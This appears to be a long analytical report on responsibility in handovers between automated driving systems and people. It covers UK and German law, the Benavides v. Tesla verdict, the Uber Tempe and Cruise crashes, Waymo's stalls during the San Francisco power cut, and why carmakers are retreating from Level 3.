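| She sleeps through the whole request | Fallback is hers | Probably | Possibly, once the transition period has ended |
| A fault she can feel, with no request | Fallback is hers | If the fault was obvious | Normally not, unless the danger was obvious at the start |

If a commuter is answering messages while the system drives and the car fails to brake for a van, she has not broken German or British law. The two countries' laws differ, however, if the car lets her use the system in conditions it cannot handle.

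Suppose an automated driving system starts in thick fog because a sensor failed to detect the fog. In the UK, the driver keeps her immunity unless someone deliberately tampered with the car to make the feature available and she knew about it. In Germany, the fog may be an "obvious circumstance" that requires her to take over. The British rule makes the company responsible for its own check of the conditions. Germany also uses the driver as a second check, which could prevent some crashes but depends on someone who is allowed to look away.

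A driver who is still putting down her laptop three seconds after the takeover request is reacting about as fast as most people in the takeover experiments. A German court would have little reason to call that culpable hesitation, but it might decide otherwise if she saw the request and chose to finish an email. A British court would not have to consider the email, because the transition period would still be running.

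The driver's position is less certain in California because she is the operator before, during and after the handover. Whether she was negligent would depend on what a reasonable person would have done with a feature whose maker told her she could look away.

Under the UN regulation, the person in the driver's seat does not take over the driving just by touching the wheel. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, explains that the British authorisation for each feature will have to specify how the feature switches on and off. Her role may therefore stay the same if she only rests a hand on the wheel, but end if she turns it firmly.

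A driver may take control too late for anyone to avoid a crash. For example, the system may have followed a van too closely, and the driver may have taken over half a second before impact. The British Act protects her if the crash results from something the car did earlier and her own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Without this rule, a driver who grabbed the wheel to try to help would be worse off than one who sat still.

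Responsibility is harder to decide if, ten seconds later, the commuter is driving but has not yet noticed a motorcycle beside her, and she changes lanes and hits it. Experiments suggest that many drivers are still regaining situational awareness at that point. A court could take this into account under the words "in the circumstances", but it might still find that a careful driver who had just looked up would have stayed in her lane.

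If the feature stays off when the commuter presses the button and she then drives into the van, the usual law applies in all three countries, because she was the driver throughout. A claim that the manufacturer should have made the feature available would probably fail, since she lost only a convenience and still had full use of the car.

She might have a better claim if the display led her to think that the feature had started. She could argue that the design was confusing, which could reduce her share of the fault in a civil case. She still would not have the British immunity, which applies only if the feature is actually on.

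Under German law, a user breaches her duty to remain receptive as soon as she falls asleep. But the breach matters for civil liability only if it contributed to the crash. If the car hits a van without issuing a takeover request, her sleep did not contribute, because an awake user reading a novel would not have prevented the crash either.

The British Act has no separate duty to stay receptive. It requires the user-in-charge to be "in position to exercise control", which seems to refer to where she is sitting, so she probably keeps the role while asleep but not if she climbs into the back seat. If nobody is in a position to control the car, using it is an offence unless the car has a feature authorised to run without a user-in-charge and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

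If part of the suspension breaks and the car begins to pull to the left, but the system does not detect the fault, SAE expects a fallback-ready user to notice and respond. German law reaches much the same result through its rule on obvious circumstances, though less directly, because the rule is worded in terms of the system's "intended use".

In the UK, the user commits an offence if, when she switches the feature on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the state of the car made it dangerous to use in that way. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A tyre worn down to the cords before the trip could therefore lead to a conviction, but a sound tyre that bursts on the way would not, even if she felt it burst and did nothing. The offences therefore don't fully enforce the role that SAE assigns to her.

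### Benavides v. Tesla

At Level 2, the driver is still driving even while the feature steers, and so is the obvious defendant after a crash. A Florida case tested whether the manufacturer could share the liability.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through the end of a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's set speed and prevented it from braking.

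McGee settled separately with the victims' side. The case against Tesla went to trial in the federal court in Miami, where the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Part of their case was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which the NTSB had criticised after the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. If the system had refused to engage on that road, McGee could not have used it there. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying he was speeding, had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road.

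On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% and Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Florida law makes each party liable only for its own share of the compensation, so Tesla's bill was

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial.

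The jury accepted that McGee had the driving task and gave him most of the fault, but it also found the product defective. On that view, a driver's duty to supervise does not excuse a manufacturer from designing for drivers who predictably fail to supervise. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. He was inattentive, but he had also misunderstood what the car would do with his foot on the pedal.

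The one-third share reflects one driver, one road and what the jury heard about Tesla's marketing and conduct, so it should not be treated as the normal share for a manufacturer. The punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of Tesla's bill, are meant to punish and deter, not to measure how much of the crash Tesla caused. The case also involved a 2019 car, and a jury might decide differently about a newer one that monitors the driver's eyes.

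### The Uber crash in Tempe

The criminal case that drew the most attention was against Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver for Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car, and police found that her phone had been streaming a television show.

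The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the category it discarded her earlier positions and so failed to predict her path.
- 1.2 seconds before, it recognised a dangerous situation. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second at this point, in case of a false alarm.
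- 0.2 seconds before, it sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- 0.02 seconds before, Vasquez turned the steering wheel, which switched the system off.

The time budget was a fifth of a second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Uber was relying on Vasquez to see the danger without any alert.

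The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

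Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said that she had been listening to the show, not watching it, and had been looking at a work device. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In this case prosecutors charged only the driver, although the safety investigation found causes throughout the company. This is partly because the offences require proof of an individual's guilty state of mind. A prosecutor can show that a driver looked down, but it is much harder to trace a one-second braking delay to a single employee with that state of mind. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so the civil courts never had to divide the fault.

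### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has a name for the position Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology and its maker. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

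1. Designers, managers and regulators share control of an automated system with the person who operates it.
2. The law and the public still tend to look for one person who was in charge.
3. The operator is closest to the accident, and her last action or omission is the easiest to see.
4. As the system does more, the operator has less real control over what happens.
5. She therefore attracts more of the blame than her share of the control would justify.

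One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish draws attention to the system that had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned the aircraft to them in a confusing state, while much of the public discussion focused on their errors. In the terms used for cars, the autopilot's disconnection was an unplanned withdrawal with almost no useful warning.

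The Tempe crash supports the first premise well, since Uber chose the braking delay, the crew size and the emergency-braking setting. The second and third premises have weakened somewhat. The NTSB routinely looks beyond the operator, and the Benavides jury was willing to blame a company that was not at the scene. The damages against Tesla also show that the presence of a human driver does not always protect the manufacturer from liability, at least in an American civil court.

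Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise, and the usual reply to Elish is that the driver accepted the role. Vasquez took a paid job watching the road, and McGee chose to switch Autopilot on. Both had agreed to look up, which they could do without controlling the software. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame *tracing*. A person who cannot respond at the moment of the crash may still be to blame if her own earlier choice, such as picking up a phone, put her in that state.

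The argument that drivers are responsible because they agreed to supervise is convincing when the driver was looking at a phone. It is weaker when the driver watches the road as agreed and still fails to respond. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, some drivers crashed while looking at the object they hit. They had agreed to supervise, but half an hour of reliable automation had made them bad at it, and their agreement could not restore the ability they had lost.

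To accept responsibility, a driver must also have some idea of what it involves. If the manual does not mention that the car may fail to brake for a stopped lorry, an owner who believes it will brake has not agreed to the job she has. Manufacturers' advertising can further weaken the claim that she accepted responsibility if it makes the feature sound more capable than it is.

Blaming the company more does not require blaming the driver less, though both sides sometimes assume it does. A jury dividing compensation has to make its percentages add up to 100, but moral blame has no such rule. Vasquez can be fully to blame for looking away while Uber is fully to blame for building a test in which one lapse of attention could kill. Elish's warning is most useful when an inquiry examines only the driver's conduct, but it gives no reason to ignore that conduct.

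At Level 3 the argument changes, because the user agreed only to respond to a request, not to watch the road. Blaming her for missing a van while the system was driving would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone, and the British immunity prevents it in criminal law. The German rule on obvious circumstances leaves slightly more room for such blame, depending on how much a court expects someone absorbed in a film to notice.

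### Systems that switch off just before impact

In the Tempe crash, the automated system was off at impact because Vasquez had turned the wheel 0.02 seconds earlier. A count that included only crashes with the system on at impact would have omitted this one.

The same problem came up in NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which later led to the 2023 recall. In June 2022 the agency described 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles at the scene of an earlier incident. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with available video, the driver would have been able to see the scene ahead for about eight seconds.

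The finding does not establish that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could deny involvement, although some commentators took it as evidence of this. Automatic emergency braking or a driver's last-moment swerve can also end the assistance, and Tesla says its own statistics count a crash if Autopilot was on within the five seconds before it. Tesla's intention matters little to the driver, because no one can take over usefully in under a second. A system that was driving until then should therefore count as involved, even if it was off at impact.

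NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which dates from June 2021, requires a company to report a qualifying crash if the Level 2 feature or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, even if it was off by the time of the crash. The amended order that took effect in June 2025 kept this window but narrowed the qualifying Level 2 crashes to those that involve a death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag that went off.

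A car travelling at 70 mph on a motorway covers about 940 metres in 30 seconds, so a count that uses a 30-second window will include some crashes in which the driver had taken over calmly and then made an unrelated mistake. A five-second window would exclude most of these, but it would also miss crashes in which the driver took the wheel promptly and had not yet worked out what was around them. The road study by Pipkorn and colleagues suggests that working this out can take 15 seconds or more. The longer window is better for a regulator looking for defects, because excluding a relevant crash may hide a pattern, which is worse than having investigators spend time on an irrelevant one.

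Crash reports are a poor basis for assigning fault because they show only that the system was on shortly before the crash. A newspaper that adds them up as "crashes caused by Autopilot" has misread them. The reporting window also misses one of the six cases, in which a feature refuses to start and the driver then crashes. The company has to report such a crash only if the feature was on in the previous 30 seconds. The data can therefore reveal handovers that went badly, but not whether drivers were worse off after a refusal.

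Investigators can tell these cases apart if they know when the request began, when the driver first acted and when the system switched off. German law requires Level 3 cars to record when the system was in use and when it issued any takeover request. From those records, a court can at least see how much time the commuter had to take over.

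## Stopping the car instead, and the case for skipping Level 3

Some engineers and carmakers think a car should never depend on a person who was free to look away. They would sell cars that the driver supervises throughout and cars that need no driver within their operational design domain (ODD), with nothing in between. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who have looked away from the road resume control unreliably.
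2. A Level 4 car does not need them, because it can bring itself to a safe stop.
3. A driver who has to supervise all the time is easier to keep ready than one who may look away.
4. Makers should therefore offer supervised driving or Level 4, and skip Level 3.

The takeover experiments support the first premise fairly well. Most people respond within ten seconds, but a minority take much longer, and many start driving before they have understood the traffic. The third premise often goes unstated, but without it the argument would also count against supervised driving.

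### Google's test drivers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, rejected handovers because of a test on Google's staff. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) dates the test to the autumn of 2012. Google lent Lexus cars to volunteers from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers merged onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Each had signed a form promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

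The volunteers liked the cars. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the cameras recorded a man searching the back seat for his laptop at 65 mph because he wanted to charge his phone. John Krafcik, whose account is second-hand because he only joined as chief executive in 2015, described others texting, putting on make-up and falling asleep. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google ended the test after a few weeks because of the sleeping driver. Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* reports that the company decided a couple of days later to work only on cars that need no human help.

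Google had also considered a car that would sound an alert when the driver had to take over. It judged this unsafe after watching the videos, because the drivers had "lost contextual awareness", according to Krafcik in Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. Waymo's 2015 account also cites two outside studies. Drivers in one needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and some in the other took up to 17 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph covers nearly 500 metres.

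The test is weaker evidence about Level 3 than its fame suggests, because the volunteers were supposed to watch the road and supervise the car. In a Level 3 car, a man who looked away to find his laptop would have broken no rule as long as he could still respond to a request to take over. Google's evidence is therefore mainly relevant to the third premise, and it counts against that premise because people who had promised to supervise stopped doing so within weeks.

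Waymo gave up both supervised driving and handovers, which was consistent with what it reported from Google's test. A carmaker that cites the test as a reason to skip Level 3 but sells a hands-free Level 2 feature has to explain why its customers will behave better than Google's volunteers. It can point out that cars now check the driver's eyes and sound an alert, whereas Google only filmed. That difference is real, but the BlueCruise crashes showed how easily a driver can satisfy such a check. Waymo's account of the test is also anecdotal, doesn't give the number of volunteers who misbehaved, and comes from a company that now sells driverless rides.

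### How a driverless car decides where to stop

The second premise is true in that a Level 4 car can stop without help, but whether the stop is safe depends on where the car is and why it has to stop. There are three main options.

| Option | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Steering or sensors have failed badly, or the car may have hit somebody | Traffic behind runs into the car, or it blocks an ambulance |
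| Pull over | The car can still detect what is around it and steer, and there is room at the side | The car has to cross other people's paths, and the map may be wrong about the kerb |
| Drive on slowly to a better place | The fault is minor and the place is near | The car keeps relying on a system that has begun to fail |

A flat tyre in a tunnel shows how the considerations can conflict. Stopping at once leaves the car in poor light with no shoulder. Driving on at walking pace ruins the wheel but may get everyone out. If the car has lost its forward camera instead, driving on slowly could make it hit the tunnel wall.

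After a collision, software has to choose within moments whether to pull out of traffic or stay put. A recall document published by NHTSA describes how the robotaxis of Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, did this. A collision-detection system made the choice based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a "minimal risk condition" does not necessarily carry the lowest risk available, despite its name. He also notes that the SAE standard disclaims any authority over safety.

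### What remote staff do

When the software cannot determine what to do, a Level 4 service can call on remote staff. An employee sees what the car's cameras show and answers a question or confirms a plan, which the car then carries out. Remote staff usually do not steer the car themselves.

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote centre in Arizona, at least 700 miles from its cars in San Francisco. A separate team on the ground recovered stuck cars. Nobody watched each car continuously, so the remote staff could help a car only after it had connected to them.

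One employee also serves many cars. This keeps the cost down, and it works as long as the cars need help at different times.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked only just before it hit her, and one of its front wheels ran over her.

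Its next decision made her injuries worse. Koopman reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, with times counted from the robotaxi's impact:

- At 0 seconds, the car hit her at 18.6 mph.
- At 1.78 seconds, it had stopped, with the woman underneath.
- At 1.83 seconds, it set off again to pull over, dragging her.
- Within 5 seconds, remote staff had a video connection. The car was already moving.
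- At 5.8 seconds, the software registered that one wheel was turning out of step with the others, and it began to stop the car.
- At 8.8 seconds, the car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car might have continued for up to 100 feet without the fault at the wheel. The wheel was not turning as expected because her body was resisting the car's movement, and the software cut the manoeuvre short without identifying the cause.

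In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the engineering consultancy Exponent explained why the car pulled over. Just before the impact, the woman was so low and so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software classified her as having been at the side of the car. It was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop with no further movement.

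The first error mattered because of a second one, in the robotaxi's map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had met the requirement. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position and searched for a better one. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not identify or track them.

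Exponent writes in its summary that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, but Koopman, citing a figure in the same report, says that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. They agree about what followed, and Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

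Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision. A rough comparison supports him. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, moving off at once is worthwhile only when the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in 10,000. Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it had no basis for putting the chance that low.

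Pressure from San Francisco may have contributed to the choice to move so quickly. The city had been complaining for months about robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this could have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way. If so, a rule meant to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic led to a worse kind of stop.

The recall that followed covered 950 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023). California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, largely because the company had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. General Motors wound down the robotaxi business in late 2024.

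### Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described some Waymo cars stopping with their hazard lights blinking and not crossing, and others stopping in the middle of an intersection while drivers swerved around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

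Such a backlog can form quickly. In a hypothetical case, ten employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If a power cut raises demand to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. Doubling the staff would raise capacity to 40 a minute, but the queue would still grow.

Some of the stalled cars also blocked each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argued that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for remote staff if the system handles every car separately.

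Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks. Waymo's account does not give the number of cars that stalled or how long they waited, so it is hard to say how often the system failed across the 7,000 crossings.

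Cruise's car moved after a collision when it should have waited for remote staff. Waymo's cars waited for remote staff at dark traffic lights, though most of them could probably have kept driving. No single rule about asking for help would have fixed both problems. After a collision, a minute's delay matters little compared with the injury it might prevent. At a dark traffic light, the car has hit nobody and can usually do what a human driver does, and hundreds of one-minute delays together block traffic across a city.

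The power cut also showed a difference from Level 3 that arguments for skipping it tend to leave out. A fleet of 500 Level 3 cars has 500 people in the driver's seats, so nobody has to wait for help if every car reaches its limits at the same moment.

### Suspending the whole service

A robotaxi company can avoid some stops by not sending cars out. When a flood or storm is approaching, staff can close part of the service area or stop all bookings, so that most cars are parked before the roads become impassable. On Christmas Day 2025, five days after the power cut, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning.

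A suspension like this is a refusal to engage, applied to a whole city. People with time to think make one decision based on a forecast, instead of leaving hundreds of cars to respond separately once they are already in the water. The timing matters because cars carrying passengers when the warning comes still have to finish the trip or find a place to stop. If the company suspends service early, it strands customers on a night when the streets may not flood. If it waits, it relies on each car to detect standing water, whose depth is hard to measure with a camera.

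When a company suspends service in a storm, the would-be passenger has to find another way home, which may not be safer. She may walk or call a taxi whose human driver is willing to go out in the storm, and the company's crash record will not include that trip.

If a private Level 4 car declined to go on, it could let its owner drive, provided she was fit and licensed. She might be less ready to drive than a Level 3 user, because a Level 4 car allows her to sleep. But the car would not need her to respond, and it could stay parked until she was fully awake.

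### What Level 3 offers

Supporters' first argument for Level 3 is that it saves drivers time. "We can start saving them time immediately," said Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, in a report by TimesLIVE, a South African news site. A Level 2 feature may make a commute less tiring, as Google's volunteers found, but the driver still has to watch the road. With a Level 3 feature, she can spend that time on something else, and she can do so on motorways years before a car can manage a whole trip alone.

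A narrow ODD also makes many handovers predictable. On a fixed stretch of motorway, the car can tell the driver about her exit several minutes ahead and give notice in stages, which helped slow responders in the experiments. It can also give early notice of tunnels and nightfall. But the car leaves a narrow ODD more often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list bad weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and darkness among the conditions that lead to regular requests, and only some of these appear on a map. A wider ODD would mean fewer handovers, but the remaining ones would probably be harder to foresee.

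Levels 2 and 3 also differ in who is responsible for a crash. At Level 2 the driver is responsible, even though the car does most of the driving. At Level 3 the manufacturer takes on the driving while its system is engaged, and the law in Germany and Britain largely protects a user who looks away as permitted. That protection is less clear in America, where liability at Level 3 remains unsettled, according to a law journal article cited by TimesLIVE.

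These points are stronger when the alternative to Level 3 is a hands-free Level 2 car. In a Level 3 car with UN approval, the driver in the San Antonio crash would have been allowed to look at the screen, and the system would have been responsible for stopping for the stationary car. Level 3 is the better design for a driver who will look away regardless of the instructions.

The approved Level 3 car also does much of what the second premise claims for Level 4, since it has to stop by itself if the driver does not respond, but it still needs her after some serious failures. Smith told TimesLIVE that the hard part is detecting that a person is needed, warning her and continuing to drive until she takes over, which he said would take "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". He would prefer Level 4 in a wide enough range of conditions to be useful.

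A car that can keep driving safely for much longer than that, after almost any failure, is close to Level 4. Reaching Level 4 therefore takes more of the same kind of engineering, and the maker has to decide whether to finish that work before selling the feature or let the driver cover the remaining cases.

### Launches and withdrawals

Mercedes-Benz was the only maker to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. It launched DRIVE PILOT in California and Nevada in 2023 and paused it at the start of 2026. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. Mercedes-Benz had also ended its contract with Luminar, its lidar supplier, which later went bankrupt. A spokesman said a system with "much more customer benefit" would follow in two or three years.

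Mercedes-Benz had changed its plan by November 2026. Jörg Burzer, its technology chief, said the company had entered Level 3 too early. According to Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, it now intends to improve its Level 2 system, skip Level 3 and release a Level 4 car some time after 2030.

S&P Global describes similar retreats by two other makers. BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot system from the 7 Series in the 2026 facelift. Its head of research and development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 before it went on sale.

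Ford and General Motors, by contrast, plan to introduce eyes-off driving on motorways in 2028. Ford wants to offer it on affordable electric models. Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the driver will have to take over when prompted. General Motors will start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, before extending the system to its best-selling petrol SUVs and pickups.

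General Motors rejects the Level 3 label, though. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026. In *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, Walford (2026) reports Anderson's reasoning that a gap separates cars that need a ready human from cars that do not, even though the numbered levels look like a continuous scale, and that General Motors means to skip Level 3. Anderson describes a system that can operate safely without continuous supervision.

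That description fits Level 3 as well as Level 4. The test vehicles have duplicate steering, braking and low-voltage power, which would help a car stop itself after a failure. But earlier reports described a launch limited to mapped motorways, with the driver taking over at the exits. Anderson is right if the car can always find a safe stop when the driver does not respond. Otherwise it is Level 3, regardless of what General Motors calls it.

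| Maker | Eyes-off system | Plan in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | DRIVE PILOT, from 2023 in the US | Better Level 2 now, Level 4 after 2030 | Perez |
| BMW | Personal Pilot, in the 7 Series | Removed in the 2026 facelift; might return if it can make money | S&P Global |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive, never on sale | Shelved in 2025 | S&P Global |
| Ford | None yet | Level 3 on motorways in 2028 | Broadband Breakfast |
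| General Motors | None yet | Eyes-off on motorways in 2028, not called Level 3 | Walford |
| Volkswagen | None yet | Level 3 in China in the second half of 2027 | Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* |

In practice, Tesla follows the advice to skip Level 3. It sells car owners a driving feature that they must supervise and runs a small robotaxi service, but it has offered nothing between the two.

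In December 2025, China's government issued its first permits for Level 3 cars, covering two models. One, from Changan, is allowed to drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on approved roads in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, is allowed to do so at up to 80 km/h on approved expressways in Beijing. These limits resemble those that frustrated customers in Germany and California, so the trials may provide more evidence about handovers than about demand.

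### Unsafe handovers or a poor product

The carmakers that retreated from Level 3 have blamed cost, weak demand and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed the industry and estimated that developing a motorway Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, about double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works in cities, according to TimesLIVE. Krafcik, now on the board of the carmaker Rivian, says Level 3 isn't worth the effort.

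Refusals raise the price of each hour of use. A commuter who spends 30 minutes a day in slow motorway traffic, 220 days a year, would have 110 hours in which to use DRIVE PILOT. At $2,500 a year, that comes to about $23 an hour, not counting the hardware. If rain, darkness, roadworks or a tunnel rules out half the time, the price rises to about $45 an hour. She also can't plan to work on the way home, because she won't know whether the system will turn on until she presses the button.

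Liability probably made this worse. S&P Global links these systems' narrow operating conditions and speed caps to the maker's responsibility while they run. A company that pays for the crashes has good reason to keep the system off in doubtful conditions, which gives the customer fewer hours of use for the same subscription. Even after Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed to 95 km/h in Germany, the system was too restricted to last.

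None of this shows that handovers are unsafe. The stated reasons for the change are commercial, and the new product fits them. It is a Level 2 system that steers through whole cities and depends on the driver's attention all the time. That would be a strange replacement if Mercedes-Benz had concluded that its customers could not be trusted to return their attention to the road after looking away. It would not be absurd, because drivers using a Level 2 system are never supposed to look away.

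The retreats do not show that handovers are safe either. A maker has little to gain from announcing that its customers took over badly. The systems also ran in few cars and mostly at low speeds, so a clean record would prove little. If owners had completed 10,000 takeovers without a serious crash, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a commuter who took over twice a day, 220 days a year, would have a serious crash about every seven or eight years.

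Each withdrawal interrupts the customer's work and requires a handover, so it is both a commercial and a safety problem. Bazilinskyy and colleagues count frequent takeover requests among the human-factors problems that contributed to the setbacks, which suggests that customers disliked the same events that worry safety researchers. The stricter conditions for starting the system, suggested earlier for safety, would therefore also suit customers if the system then kept driving to a known exit.

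Once Ford's and General Motors' cars are on the road, their sales could show which of the two explanations is right. If the systems work on most motorways in most weather and still sell badly, narrow operating conditions were not the main problem. Sales figures will not show how well drivers coped with takeovers. To show that, the makers would have to publish how many takeover requests their cars issued, how many drivers failed to respond in time, and how many crashed within half a minute of taking over.
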